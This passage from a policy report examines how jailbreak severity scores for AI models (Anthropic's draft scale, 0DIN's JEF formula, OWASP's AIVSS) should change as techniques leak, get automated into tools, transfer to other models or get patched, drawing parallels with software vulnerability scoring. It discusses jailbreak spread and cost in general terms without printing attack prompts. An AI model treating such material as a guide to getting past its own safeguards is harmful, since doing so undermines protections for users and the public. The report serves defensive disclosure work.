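To apply this reasoning to an old technique, an assessor has to check what else has become available. Suppose a jailbreak scores 4 for capability gain because no other public model offers the same help. If open models still trail the best closed ones by the four to eight months that UK AISI cited for 2025, the jailbreak could lose most of that score within a year, even if the developer never fixes it.

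Spread has the opposite effect and usually works faster. When someone publishes a confidential technique, its discoverability score can go from zero to the maximum in a day. Publication alone shouldn't change the score for ease of weaponization, because the assessor already assumes that the attacker has the technique. But if someone builds the technique into a tool that does the prompting and retrying, that score rises too. A dangerous new jailbreak is therefore likely to become more severe at first, then less severe as other models catch up.

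Anthropic counts weaker AI models among the existing tools, but doesn't say whether that includes models the attacker must also jailbreak. FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak that gets Grok 4.5 to help with cyberattacks would cost an attacker about $206. If a jailbroken Grok counts as an existing tool and can do the task, a jailbreak of Fable 5 for the same task adds almost nothing and should get a low score. One developer's weak safeguards would then make jailbreaks of every developer's models look less severe, even though attackers as a group had gained.

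The rule for confidential techniques can also leave a score of 0 out of date. A trusted reporter can keep a jailbreak secret but can't stop others from finding it, for example through an automated search. If the jailbreak leaked on a private criminal channel, the 0 would also stay in place until someone noticed. In the Discord case that Shen and colleagues documented, noticing took more than three months.

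### The Frontier Model Forum and OWASP

According to Ferreira, the Frontier Model Forum's November 2026 proposal grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria resemble the first three axes of CJS, possibly because Google belongs to the Forum and also worked on Anthropic's draft. Discoverability has no obvious counterpart among the three. On a scale with only those criteria, publishing a jailbreak would change its rating only if the assessor counted obtaining the technique as part of deploying it. Otherwise, the jailbreak would get the same rating whether one researcher knew about it or anyone could copy it online.

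OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used guidance on software security, started earlier. Its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), now at version 0.8, covers much more than jailbreaks, including poisoned training data and manipulated models. Its developers have begun with the risks of AI agents. A founding member of the project writes in Resilient Cyber that AIVSS includes exploitability factors, so the score accounts for the attacker's effort in some form.

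AIVSS also includes decision trees from SSVC, the scheme that sorts flaws by the response they need. SSVC users record, among other things, whether anyone is exploiting a flaw, which can change from day to day. That gives AIVSS users a place to note new attacks, if they keep the record up to date.

With agents, the severity of a jailbreak also depends on where the model is deployed. Resilient Cyber gives the example of a technique that works on both a customer-service chatbot and a model that can change a company's live systems without supervision. The second case is far more dangerous. CVSS has environmental metrics for such differences. CJS has no separate layer for them, although an assessor could use judgment to raise the level. Resilient Cyber expects that most organisations wouldn't make these adjustments themselves, because most never did for CVSS.

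The two projects also involve some of the same people. The founding members of AIVSS include Vassilev and staff from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several US agencies. This could help the scales converge, but it also means AIVSS wouldn't be entirely independent of the companies whose models it rates.

### The JEF formula

The 0-to-10 ranking that 0DIN uses for its bounty programme is called the Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF). Multiplied out, its formula is:

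JEF score = 2.5 × BV + 1.5 × BM + 3 × RT + 3 × FD

BV reflects how many vendors the technique affects, and BM reflects how many models. RT reflects how well the technique works across different subjects, and FD reflects how dangerous the output is. Each runs from 0 to 1.

The last factor comes from a set of automated tests. Thal (2026) explains in *JEF Framework Expansion* that each test covers one kind of harm, such as illegal drugs, chemical and biological threats or copyright violations, and measures from 0 to 100 how much prohibited content the model provided. For its anthrax test, 0DIN accepts a submission for a bounty only if it scores at least 70%.

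The JEF formula does not measure the attacker's effort. This suits a buyer who wants to know how much damage a technique could do once someone has it, but it makes JEF a poor guide to how many people could carry out the attack.

Unlike CJS, JEF gives higher scores to jailbreaks that transfer between models. The number of vendors and models affected makes up 40 per cent of the weight. In CJS, breadth is the number of tasks or targets a jailbreak works on, and no axis measures how many models it works on. JEF can therefore rate a mediocre technique that works everywhere above a very dangerous one that works on a single leading model. If the dangerous technique scored 0.1 on both BV (vendors) and BM (models), it would get only 6.4 out of 10, even with full marks on the other two factors.

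A JEF score has no term for time, publication or how widely attackers use the technique, so it stays the same unless someone repeats the tests. Retesting can change the score if the technique turns out to work on more or fewer models.

### One jailbreak scored over time

In a hypothetical case, a specialist spends three months finding a jailbreak of a leading model and reports it to the developer in confidence. The jailbroken model gives expert-level help with many kinds of cyberattack, but only after skilled prompting and many retries. A month later, the method leaks onto a public forum. Two weeks after that, someone releases a tool that automates the prompting and retrying. Over the following year, other widely available models become able to give some of the same help, and then all of it.

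The table assumes that breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability each run from 0 to 2. Those ranges are invented, but the score of 0 for a confidential technique, the full marks for a public one and the maximum of 4 for capability gain follow Anthropic's draft. For JEF, the example assumes that BV and BM are both 0.2, RT is 0.5 because the technique only works for cyberattacks, and FD is 0.9 on a suitable test.

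| Stage | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease of weaponization | Discoverability | CJS sum | JEF score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential report | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5.0 |
| Method leaks | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 5.0 |
| Tool appears | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 5.0 |
| Other models partly catch up | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 5.0 |
| Other models fully catch up | 0 | not scored | not scored | not scored | 0 | 5.0 |

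Two of these results don't depend on the invented ranges. The jailbreak must be CJS-4 once the tool appears, because it then has the highest possible score on every axis, and it must be CJS-0 once other models fully catch up. A developer who kept the first rating would have underrated the jailbreak while the tool was spreading and overrated it a year later.

The sum is 8 both when the method leaks and when other models partly catch up, but these situations call for different responses. After the leak, only people skilled at prompting can use the jailbreak, and it gives them help they can't get elsewhere. By the time other models partly catch up, anyone with the tool can use it, but its advantage over those models is smaller. Account monitoring might catch the first group because they retry many times, while the second group needs few retries. Reports should include the four scores with the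 total so that officials can tell these situations apart.

JEF stays at 5.0 throughout, but it would rise if someone discovered that the jailbreak also worked on other companies' models. If BV and BM both rose to 0.6, JEF would be 1.5 + 0.9 + 1.5 + 2.7 = 6.6. The CJS sum would not change, even though attackers would have more models to choose from and the original developer's patch would no longer be enough to stop them.

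Both scales are hard to apply after a patch. If the developer blocks the technique completely just after the tool appears, discoverability still gets full marks because the method is public and the tool is available. It would be sensible to set capability gain to 0 for the patched model, since the jailbreak no longer provides anything. But Anthropic's draft mentions fixes only to say that the level can be raised when none is near, and gives no rule for lowering it after a fix arrives. With JEF, the developer or 0DIN would have to rerun the tests and reduce the count of affected models. Both results would become outdated if a reworded version of the technique got past the patch.

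## How a severity score can be kept current

Neither Anthropic's draft scale nor 0DIN's formula has a rule for when to score a jailbreak again. Software security faced this problem earlier, because attackers may ignore a flaw for months and then exploit it widely within days. Security teams now have a daily forecast of attacks, a decision tree for choosing a response and a government list of flaws that attackers already use. People who rate jailbreaks could copy parts of all three, but they lack much of the information these tools depend on.

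### How software security follows new attacks

FIRST, which owns CVSS, also publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). FIRST's *The EPSS Model* defines a score as the estimated probability that someone will observe attackers exploiting a flaw in the next 30 days. The EPSS team trains a statistical model to relate information about each flaw to daily evidence of attacks. Every day it publishes new probabilities for all flaws with a CVE identifier, a public reference number. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), the inputs include a flaw's age, its vendor, online mentions and any public exploit code. FIRST doesn't share the underlying data or the model's code, so outsiders can check the forecasts but can't reproduce them.

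The estimate can change quickly. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) reconstructs the history of a flaw published on 19 December 2025. Its EPSS score rose from 0.035 a week after publication to 0.638 after 30 days, and on 11 March 2026 the US government confirmed that attackers were exploiting the flaw. Meanwhile, the CVSS score used in the study fell from 9.9 to 8.8, only because the researchers switched to the National Vulnerability Database's rating once it was available.

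Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) produces a decision instead of a number. An analyst answers a few questions and follows a decision tree to an action, such as patching at once or waiting. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* lists common questions, including how far exploitation has gone (none, a proof of concept or active attacks), how much control an attacker gains and whether the system is reachable. *EPSS → SSVC Intro*, from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, demonstrates that analysts can use the EPSS probability as one of the answers.

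Since 2021, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has kept a public list of exploited flaws, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts 324 additions from January to 27 November 2026, up from 224 in the same period of 2025. Most of the increase came after July.

CISA's list is far from complete, and even in software, whether a flaw counts as "known exploited" depends on who keeps the list. By the same count, CISA added 146 flaws in the first half of 2026, while the security company VulnCheck added 495 to its own list of exploited flaws.

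### What BOD 26-04 changed

A Binding Operational Directive (BOD) is an order that US civilian agencies must follow. In 2021, BOD 22-01 created the KEV list and required agencies to fix the flaws on it aggressively. CISA's *BOD 26-04*, issued on 10 June 2026, keeps the list but also bases deadlines on three other facts: whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether an attacker can automate every step of the attack, and whether the attacker gains partial or total control. CISA made the change because attackers' use of AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks.

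CISA (2026) says the directive harmonises and improves BOD 22-01 and an older order on internet-facing systems. ExecutiveGov reports that the directive revokes both. Agencies may now put off low-risk fixes, but in the most serious cases they must also check whether anyone broke in before they applied the patch.

CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out all 16 combinations, which fit into eight rows.

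| Publicly exposed | Automatable | Attacker's control | Deadline if not on the KEV list | Deadline once listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | No | Total | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days and a check for break-ins |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days and a check for break-ins |
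| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days and a check for break-ins |

A change in difficulty can therefore change the deadline. If a flaw gives an attacker total control of an exposed system, but nobody has automated the attack or reported its use, the agency has 14 days. If someone finds a way to automate every step, the agency has three days, even though the flaw's CVSS base score stays the same. The agency can also gain time by taking the system off public networks. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* notes that deadlines under the directive are expected to change as the facts do. CISA's guidance gives agencies two hours after a new listing to work out whether the flaw needs the fastest response.

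According to CISA's directive, CISA publishes all the answers except exposure for every CVE identifier, but VulnCheck found that its data covered only 45.8% of flaws, leaving agencies to assess the rest themselves. An agency that looked only at automation would also miss most of the flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. The security company Tenable found that attackers can't automate the exploitation of 61% of them. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the deadlines, so there is no record yet of how well the scheme works.

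### How well forecasts pick out the dangerous flaws

Martinuz and Ceravolo compared EPSS and CVSS as ways of choosing which flaws to examine first. They took 38,368 flaws published between March and December 2025 and reconstructed each flaw's scores 30 days after publication. They then counted how many of the top 5% under each system CISA added to its list in the following 180 days. CISA added 40 of the flaws in all. The top 5% by EPSS included 16 of them and the top 5% by CVSS included five, while a random 5% would have included about two.

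For flaws published in the first quarter of 2026, the result was three out of 11 for EPSS and four out of 11 for CVSS. So few cases are weak evidence of which is better.

CVSS did badly in the 2025 group partly because so many flaws had the same score. Of the 1,919 places on its list, 1,678 went to flaws tied at 9.8, which the researchers chose by publication date. Even the best possible choice among the tied flaws would have caught only nine.

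EPSS still missed 24 of the 40, and its list contained about 120 flaws for each one that CISA later added. The test is a little unfair because EPSS forecasts attacks within 30 days, not a listing within 180, and because the study used version 4. Version 5 came out on 15 June 2026. *EPSS V5 Is Here*, by Empirical Security, the company behind the model, reports that version 5 scored 0.633 on a test of how well it ranks exploited flaws above others, up from 0.514 for version 4. A random guess would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1.

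A forecast can also arrive too late. *FORGE* (2026) cites research showing that EPSS scores are often low or missing when severe flaws enter CISA's list. It adds that EPSS reflects whether exploit code exists, but that nobody checks whether the code works.

### How long attackers take to use a published flaw

The available figures on how quickly flaws are exploited seem to contradict each other. For 2018, Google's investigators measured an average of 63 days between a patch and the first exploitation. By 2025 the average was about −7 days, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, so attacks typically began before a patch existed. But Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026) found a median of 80 days between a flaw's publication and its exploitation, down from 120 in 2025.

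Both can be right, because they measure time from different events and cover different flaws. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, included every flaw the company added to its list in the first half of 2026, and some attacks begin months or years after publication. Attacks on about half of the flaws began 80 days or more after publication, although attacks on 23% began on or before the day of publication.

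Data from attacks on live systems suggests a shorter delay. In CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026), attackers tried 36% of 332 exploited flaws within a day of publication and another 27% within a week. For the third quarter of 2026, the security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation started within a week of disclosure (reported in Pogorelec, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, 2026).

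The closest parallel to a published jailbreak is the release of working exploit code. Lagonsin (2026), in *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes*, covers a CrowdStrike study in which attackers exploited 91% of flaws within 48 hours of such code becoming public. The fastest took 35 minutes. Cerrudo (2026), in *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds*, explains that the percentage covers only flaws that CrowdStrike had seen attackers exploit, so it is not the chance of a published flaw being attacked. Most flaws are never seen exploited. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added only 1.4 flaws to its list of exploited flaws for every 100 published.

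The claim that AI has made attackers faster is less certain. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation. But Garrity found that about 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication, about as many as in 2024 and 2025, though the number of published flaws had risen sharply.

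Governments have shortened their own deadlines to keep up with attackers. When attackers began exploiting flaws in the programming language PHP in October 2026, CISA gave federal agencies two days to address them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*). A jailbreak needs no installation and little adaptation, so it could spread at least as fast as a software exploit, although nobody has published comparable measurements.

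### What jailbreaks lack

Jailbreaks have no public identifiers like CVE numbers. If two researchers report similar texts to two developers, outsiders can't easily tell whether they found the same jailbreak. Anyone who set up a register would have to decide when a reworded text counts as a new entry. The 1,405 texts that Shen and colleagues collected in 2023 would have produced 1,405 entries if each text had its own, or 131 if near copies shared one.

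Jailbreaks also lack an outside record of exploitation. For software flaws, Garrity counted 79 sources that were each the first to report attackers using at least one flaw in the first half of 2026. They included security companies that run decoy servers and analyse attacks on their customers. But a jailbreak of a hosted model leaves traces in the developer's usage logs, which outsiders can't see. If someone jailbreaks a downloaded model on their own computer, there may be no record at all. Without daily evidence of attacks, nobody can train an equivalent of EPSS for jailbreaks.

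Finally, a hosted model has no fixed version that an assessor can cite, so two tests of "Fable 5" a week apart may test different safeguards. But hosting also lets the developer patch the model for every customer at once. With ordinary software, thousands of separate system owners each have to install the fix, which is largely why CISA's deadlines exist.

### Splitting the score and giving it an expiry date

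FIRST separates a flaw's lasting properties from its changing circumstances, as CVSS does with its threat metrics. The closest equivalent for jailbreaks is the diffusion axis proposed by CNAS, which records how widely a technique has spread. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026) recommends a simpler step for EPSS, storing each score with its date and the version of the model that produced it, because a score without them can mislead. An assessor could likewise record the date of a jailbreak score, the model, the safeguards in use and whose effort the score describes.

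This takes almost no effort, and it preserves the record of how hard the jailbreak was to discover for developers who want to compare safeguards. But a separate field for changing facts is only useful if someone updates it, and experience in software security suggests that people often won't. CIS's *Security Stagflation* describes how submissions to the National Vulnerability Database, which the US government runs, rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. Because of this increase, the database began in April 2026 to prioritize flaws that are on CISA's list, in software the government uses or in critical software. Most others now wait indefinitely for a full analysis.

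A severity score could expire after a set period, such as 30 or 90 days, and the jailbreak would then count as unrated until someone assessed it again. This would show which scores had been neglected. The idea is this report's own; neither Anthropic's draft nor the main disclosure proposals include it. Nobody would have to monitor forums or usage logs, and an official couldn't cite a year-old score as though it were current.

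An expiry date on a severity score helps catch changes that nobody notices, but it is too slow to be the main way of keeping the score current. If a jailbreak's difficulty changes at random times and an assessor reviews its score every *T* days, an outdated score takes *T*/2 days on average to correct. That is 45 days with quarterly reviews and 15 with monthly ones, while attackers can use published exploit code within hours. More frequent reviews also take more work, much of it on jailbreaks that haven't changed, and a busy assessor may simply renew the old score.

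### Rescoring after set events

Under BOD 26-04, a new deadline applies from the moment a flaw enters CISA's list, so an agency doesn't wait for its next review to respond. Panfilov and colleagues similarly advise AI developers to retest their models after a much stronger open model is released.

Nobody seems to have proposed a full set of events that should prompt a new jailbreak score, so the following list is this report's own analysis. Four events change the attacker's effort enough to justify a new score: someone publishes the technique, someone builds it into a tool, it works on another model, or the developer patches it. The first two make the technique easier to reuse. Success on another model gives attackers more targets and may let them avoid the best-defended one. A patch that works makes reuse harder.

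The main advantage of this option is that assessors would spend their time only on jailbreaks whose circumstances had changed. Its main drawback is that someone has to notice the change, which could have taken months in the Discord case that Shen and colleagues documented.

Each event also needs a definition. A tool that only its maker can use changes little. "Works on another model" could mean one harmful answer or, as in FAR.AI's tests, success on 75% of the requests in a field. A patch should count only after someone has tested it against reworded versions of the jailbreak.

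### Rating the method, or assuming that it is public

An assessor can avoid part of the rewording problem by scoring the method instead of the exact prompt. A patch that blocks one wording then won't lower the score. Anthropic's draft and 0DIN's guide both refer to techniques, so this is already partly existing practice. Barton-Cooper and Gleave make the related complaint that Google's reporting forms let users flag a harmful answer but have no place to describe the method that produced it. A developer who knows the method can look for a defence against the whole class of prompts.

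But methods have no clear boundaries. If an assessor defines one as broadly as "role-play", some version of it will probably work somewhere, so the score will always be high, even though the fixed disguises in Franco's tests almost never worked on Fable 5. A narrow definition brings back the original problem because it excludes small variations. A workable compromise is to describe the method and give the easiest known way to use it on a named model.

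Another option is to score a jailbreak from the first day by how much effort it takes to reuse, as if the technique were already public. CVSS and the ease-of-weaponization axis of Anthropic's draft already do this in part, since both assume the attacker knows the flaw or technique. Scoring this way keeps the score from jumping when the technique leaks, and gives the developer a reason to fix a confidential jailbreak before then.

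Critics can reply that if assessors always assume the worst, everything will be rated critical. Software offers some evidence for this. Empirical Security says that a company that fixes every flaw with a CVSS score of 7.0 or more has to fix over half of all published flaws. In Martinuz and Ceravolo's data for early 2026, 1,603 flaws scored 9.8 or higher, but the list had room for only 758. Jailbreak scores could cluster even more, because almost any text is easy to paste.

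The problem is smaller if the assessor scores harm separately, because an easy jailbreak can then still count as minor. Reuse also isn't always easy. The texts that Hughes and colleagues found by random search often failed when reused, and some techniques still need skilled prompting after publication. It is reasonable to assume publication when deciding how soon to fix a jailbreak. The assumption is less useful for deciding which of many jailbreaks attackers are likely to use this week, because it treats a secret jailbreak and a widely downloaded one alike.

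### Forecasting use

An official deciding whether to act this week would probably find a forecast of use more helpful than any measure of difficulty. EPSS is the obvious template, but nobody appears to have proposed an equivalent for jailbreaks, so this suggestion is also the report's own analysis. A developer could start with its own logs and estimate the chance that at least one account will use a given technique in the next 30 days. The estimate could also draw on signs of attackers' motive as well as the effort required, such as discussion on criminal forums.

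There would be little data to base the forecast on. EPSS covers more than 318,000 published flaws, yet researchers found only 40 later listings in a group of 38,368. Developers know of far fewer jailbreaks, and a highly effective one may never appear in their logs. Developers would also have to share data about their users before anyone else could check the forecasts.

The forecast would also have to be paired with a rating of the harm, because the probability that a jailbreak will be used doesn't measure its severity. A jailbreak with a 90% chance of helping someone write spam may matter much less than one with a 0.1% chance of helping someone make a nerve agent.

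### One jailbreak under each option

In this invented example, a specialist spends $10,000 finding a jailbreak of a hosted model and reports it in confidence. On day 40, the text appears on a public forum. Using it still takes some skill and several banned accounts, so each harmful answer costs the next attacker $100. On day 54, someone releases a tool that cuts this to $1. On day 75, the developer blocks the text. The method still works, but an attacker has to spend $1,000 finding a new wording.

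To turn cost into a score, the example uses a simple scale on which a higher number means an easier attack:

Ease score = 10 − 2 × log₁₀(cost in dollars)

The score runs from 0 to 10 and rises two points for each tenfold fall in cost. The assessor rates the exact text except where the table lists something else, and notices every event on the day it happens.

| | Day 0: found | Day 40: published | Day 54: in a tool | Day 75: text blocked |
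|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next attacker's cost | $10,000 | $100 | $1 | $1,000 |
| Ease score for that cost | 2 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Never revised | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fixed part (discovery) and dated part (reuse) | 2 and 2 | 2 and 6 | 2 and 10 | 2 and 0 |
| Reviewed every 30 days | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Rescored after each event | 2 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Rescored after each event, rating the method | 2 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
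| Treated as public from the start, never revised | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Forecast of use within 30 days | 2% | 40% | 90% | 15% |

The forecasts are also invented, and nobody has the data to calculate real ones.

The 30-day reviews do badly in the table because it shows the scores on the days when something changed. The review on day 60 would account for both the publication and the tool, but the score of 10 would stay in place for 15 days after the patch. Over the first 90 days, the monthly score would be out of date for 35 days and the unrevised one for 50.

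Rescoring the exact text after each event gives a wrong score only at the end, when the text is blocked and its score falls to 0 even though an attacker with $1,000 can get the same help by rewording it. Rating the method avoids this error. Treating the jailbreak as public gives a useful early warning before publication and the right score on the day, but it understates the danger of the tool and then misses the effect of the patch. An assessor who assumed from the start that someone would also build a tool would give the jailbreak a 10 throughout.

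Rescoring after each event depends largely on how quickly the assessor learns of the event. If the text spread on a private channel and the assessor learned of it only on day 80, the score would have been 2 for the whole period when the jailbreak was easiest to use. If the tool also worked on a second company's model, the ease score there would be 10 even after the first company's patch, so assessors need to state which model each score applies to.

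The best approach for developers and officials is probably to rescore the method after each event, record the effort it took to discover as a separate figure, and give the score an expiry date in case someone misses an event. This approach also takes the most work.

### Regulating by a score that changes

A rule based on a score is hard to follow if the score keeps changing. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) warns that EPSS scores can be volatile because of new intelligence or changes to the scoring model. When EPSS version 5 replaced version 4, a flaw could cross a company's threshold even though nothing about the flaw had changed. A developer could reasonably object to a rule that required it to withdraw a model at a score of 7.0 and restore it at 6.9.

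CISA's directive avoids this problem because its rule stays fixed while the facts change. Agencies can see in advance which deadline will apply if a flaw enters the KEV list or an attack becomes automatable. A regulator could write a similar rule for jailbreaks. For example, a developer might have 14 days to block a dangerous technique that only a trusted researcher knows, and three days once it is public. The regulator could also let assessors raise a score immediately but lower it only after a retest, so that it wouldn't fluctuate with every partial patch. Both rules are illustrations, not published proposals.

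Leaving a score unchanged can also mislead officials. If the hypothetical jailbreak's score had stayed at 2, officials could have relied on it for months, even though it would have been wrong from day 40.

### Who should do the rescoring

Developers are the obvious people to revise a score because they can see whether customers are using a jailbreak and whether a patch is holding. But they also have the strongest reasons to keep the score low. A high score is embarrassing, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that a developer who documents a danger creates a record that may later help someone sue it for negligence. A series of rising scores for an unfixed jailbreak would be particularly awkward in such a lawsuit.

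In their article for *AI Frontiers*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose reforms that developers could adopt immediately. Each developer would publish a severity rubric detailed enough for an outside expert to apply. A researcher who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent expert, whom the developer could overrule only with its leadership's approval. The developer would publish statistics on how often it did so. Researchers could also use this process to appeal a refusal to rescore a jailbreak, for instance after showing that a patched one works again.

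They also want narrower non-disclosure agreements, with exceptions for telling governments and other affected developers. Under the current agreements, it is unclear whether a researcher who reports a jailbreak to one company may warn another whose model has the same weakness, so the second company may not know that an easy attack on its model exists. Anthropic already has a more open channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which requires no non-disclosure agreement and lets researchers report the same technique elsewhere. It doesn't pay them, and it doesn't cover chemical or biological weapons.

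For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse, modelled on CERT/CC. It would accept reports all year, grade them on one scale, notify every affected developer at the same time and give them a limited period of secrecy to fix the problem. A first step is FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that university researchers released in July 2026 to send reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process.

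The proposal provides for grading reports when they arrive, but not for regrading them later. Regrading would be a natural addition, because a clearinghouse that receives reports about many companies could notice when a jailbreak had spread to another model. It could also give each technique a public identifier. It would still need developers to tell it about patches and signs of use, but it makes sense for the clearinghouse to set the score. Participation would be voluntary at first, though, and participating companies would fund the rewards. The clearinghouse would also hold a collection of working jailbreaks that criminals would want to steal.

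Publishing revised scores also carries a risk, because attackers who see a score jump from 2 to 10 learn that an easy method exists and may go looking for it. CISA accepts a similar risk whenever it announces that a flaw is under attack, though it can do so without publishing the exploit. If a jailbreak is already on a public forum, attackers learn little from a higher score that they couldn't find out, while customers and other developers get a warning. If the jailbreak is still confidential, the clearinghouse could send the score only to the affected companies and governments. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that it publish aggregate figures once the period of secrecy ends, including how many jailbreaks each model has, how severe they are and how long fixes take.

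That secrecy needs a limit, or developers could leave a jailbreak unfixed indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, will publish details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a patch exists. It plans to cut this to 30 days in 2028 (Zorz, 2026, *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*). A short limit suits hosted models, because a fix reaches every user at once. It works less well for downloaded models, because their developers can't patch existing copies. Publishing the full prompt after 30 or 90 days would make the attack easier for as long as anyone keeps a copy.
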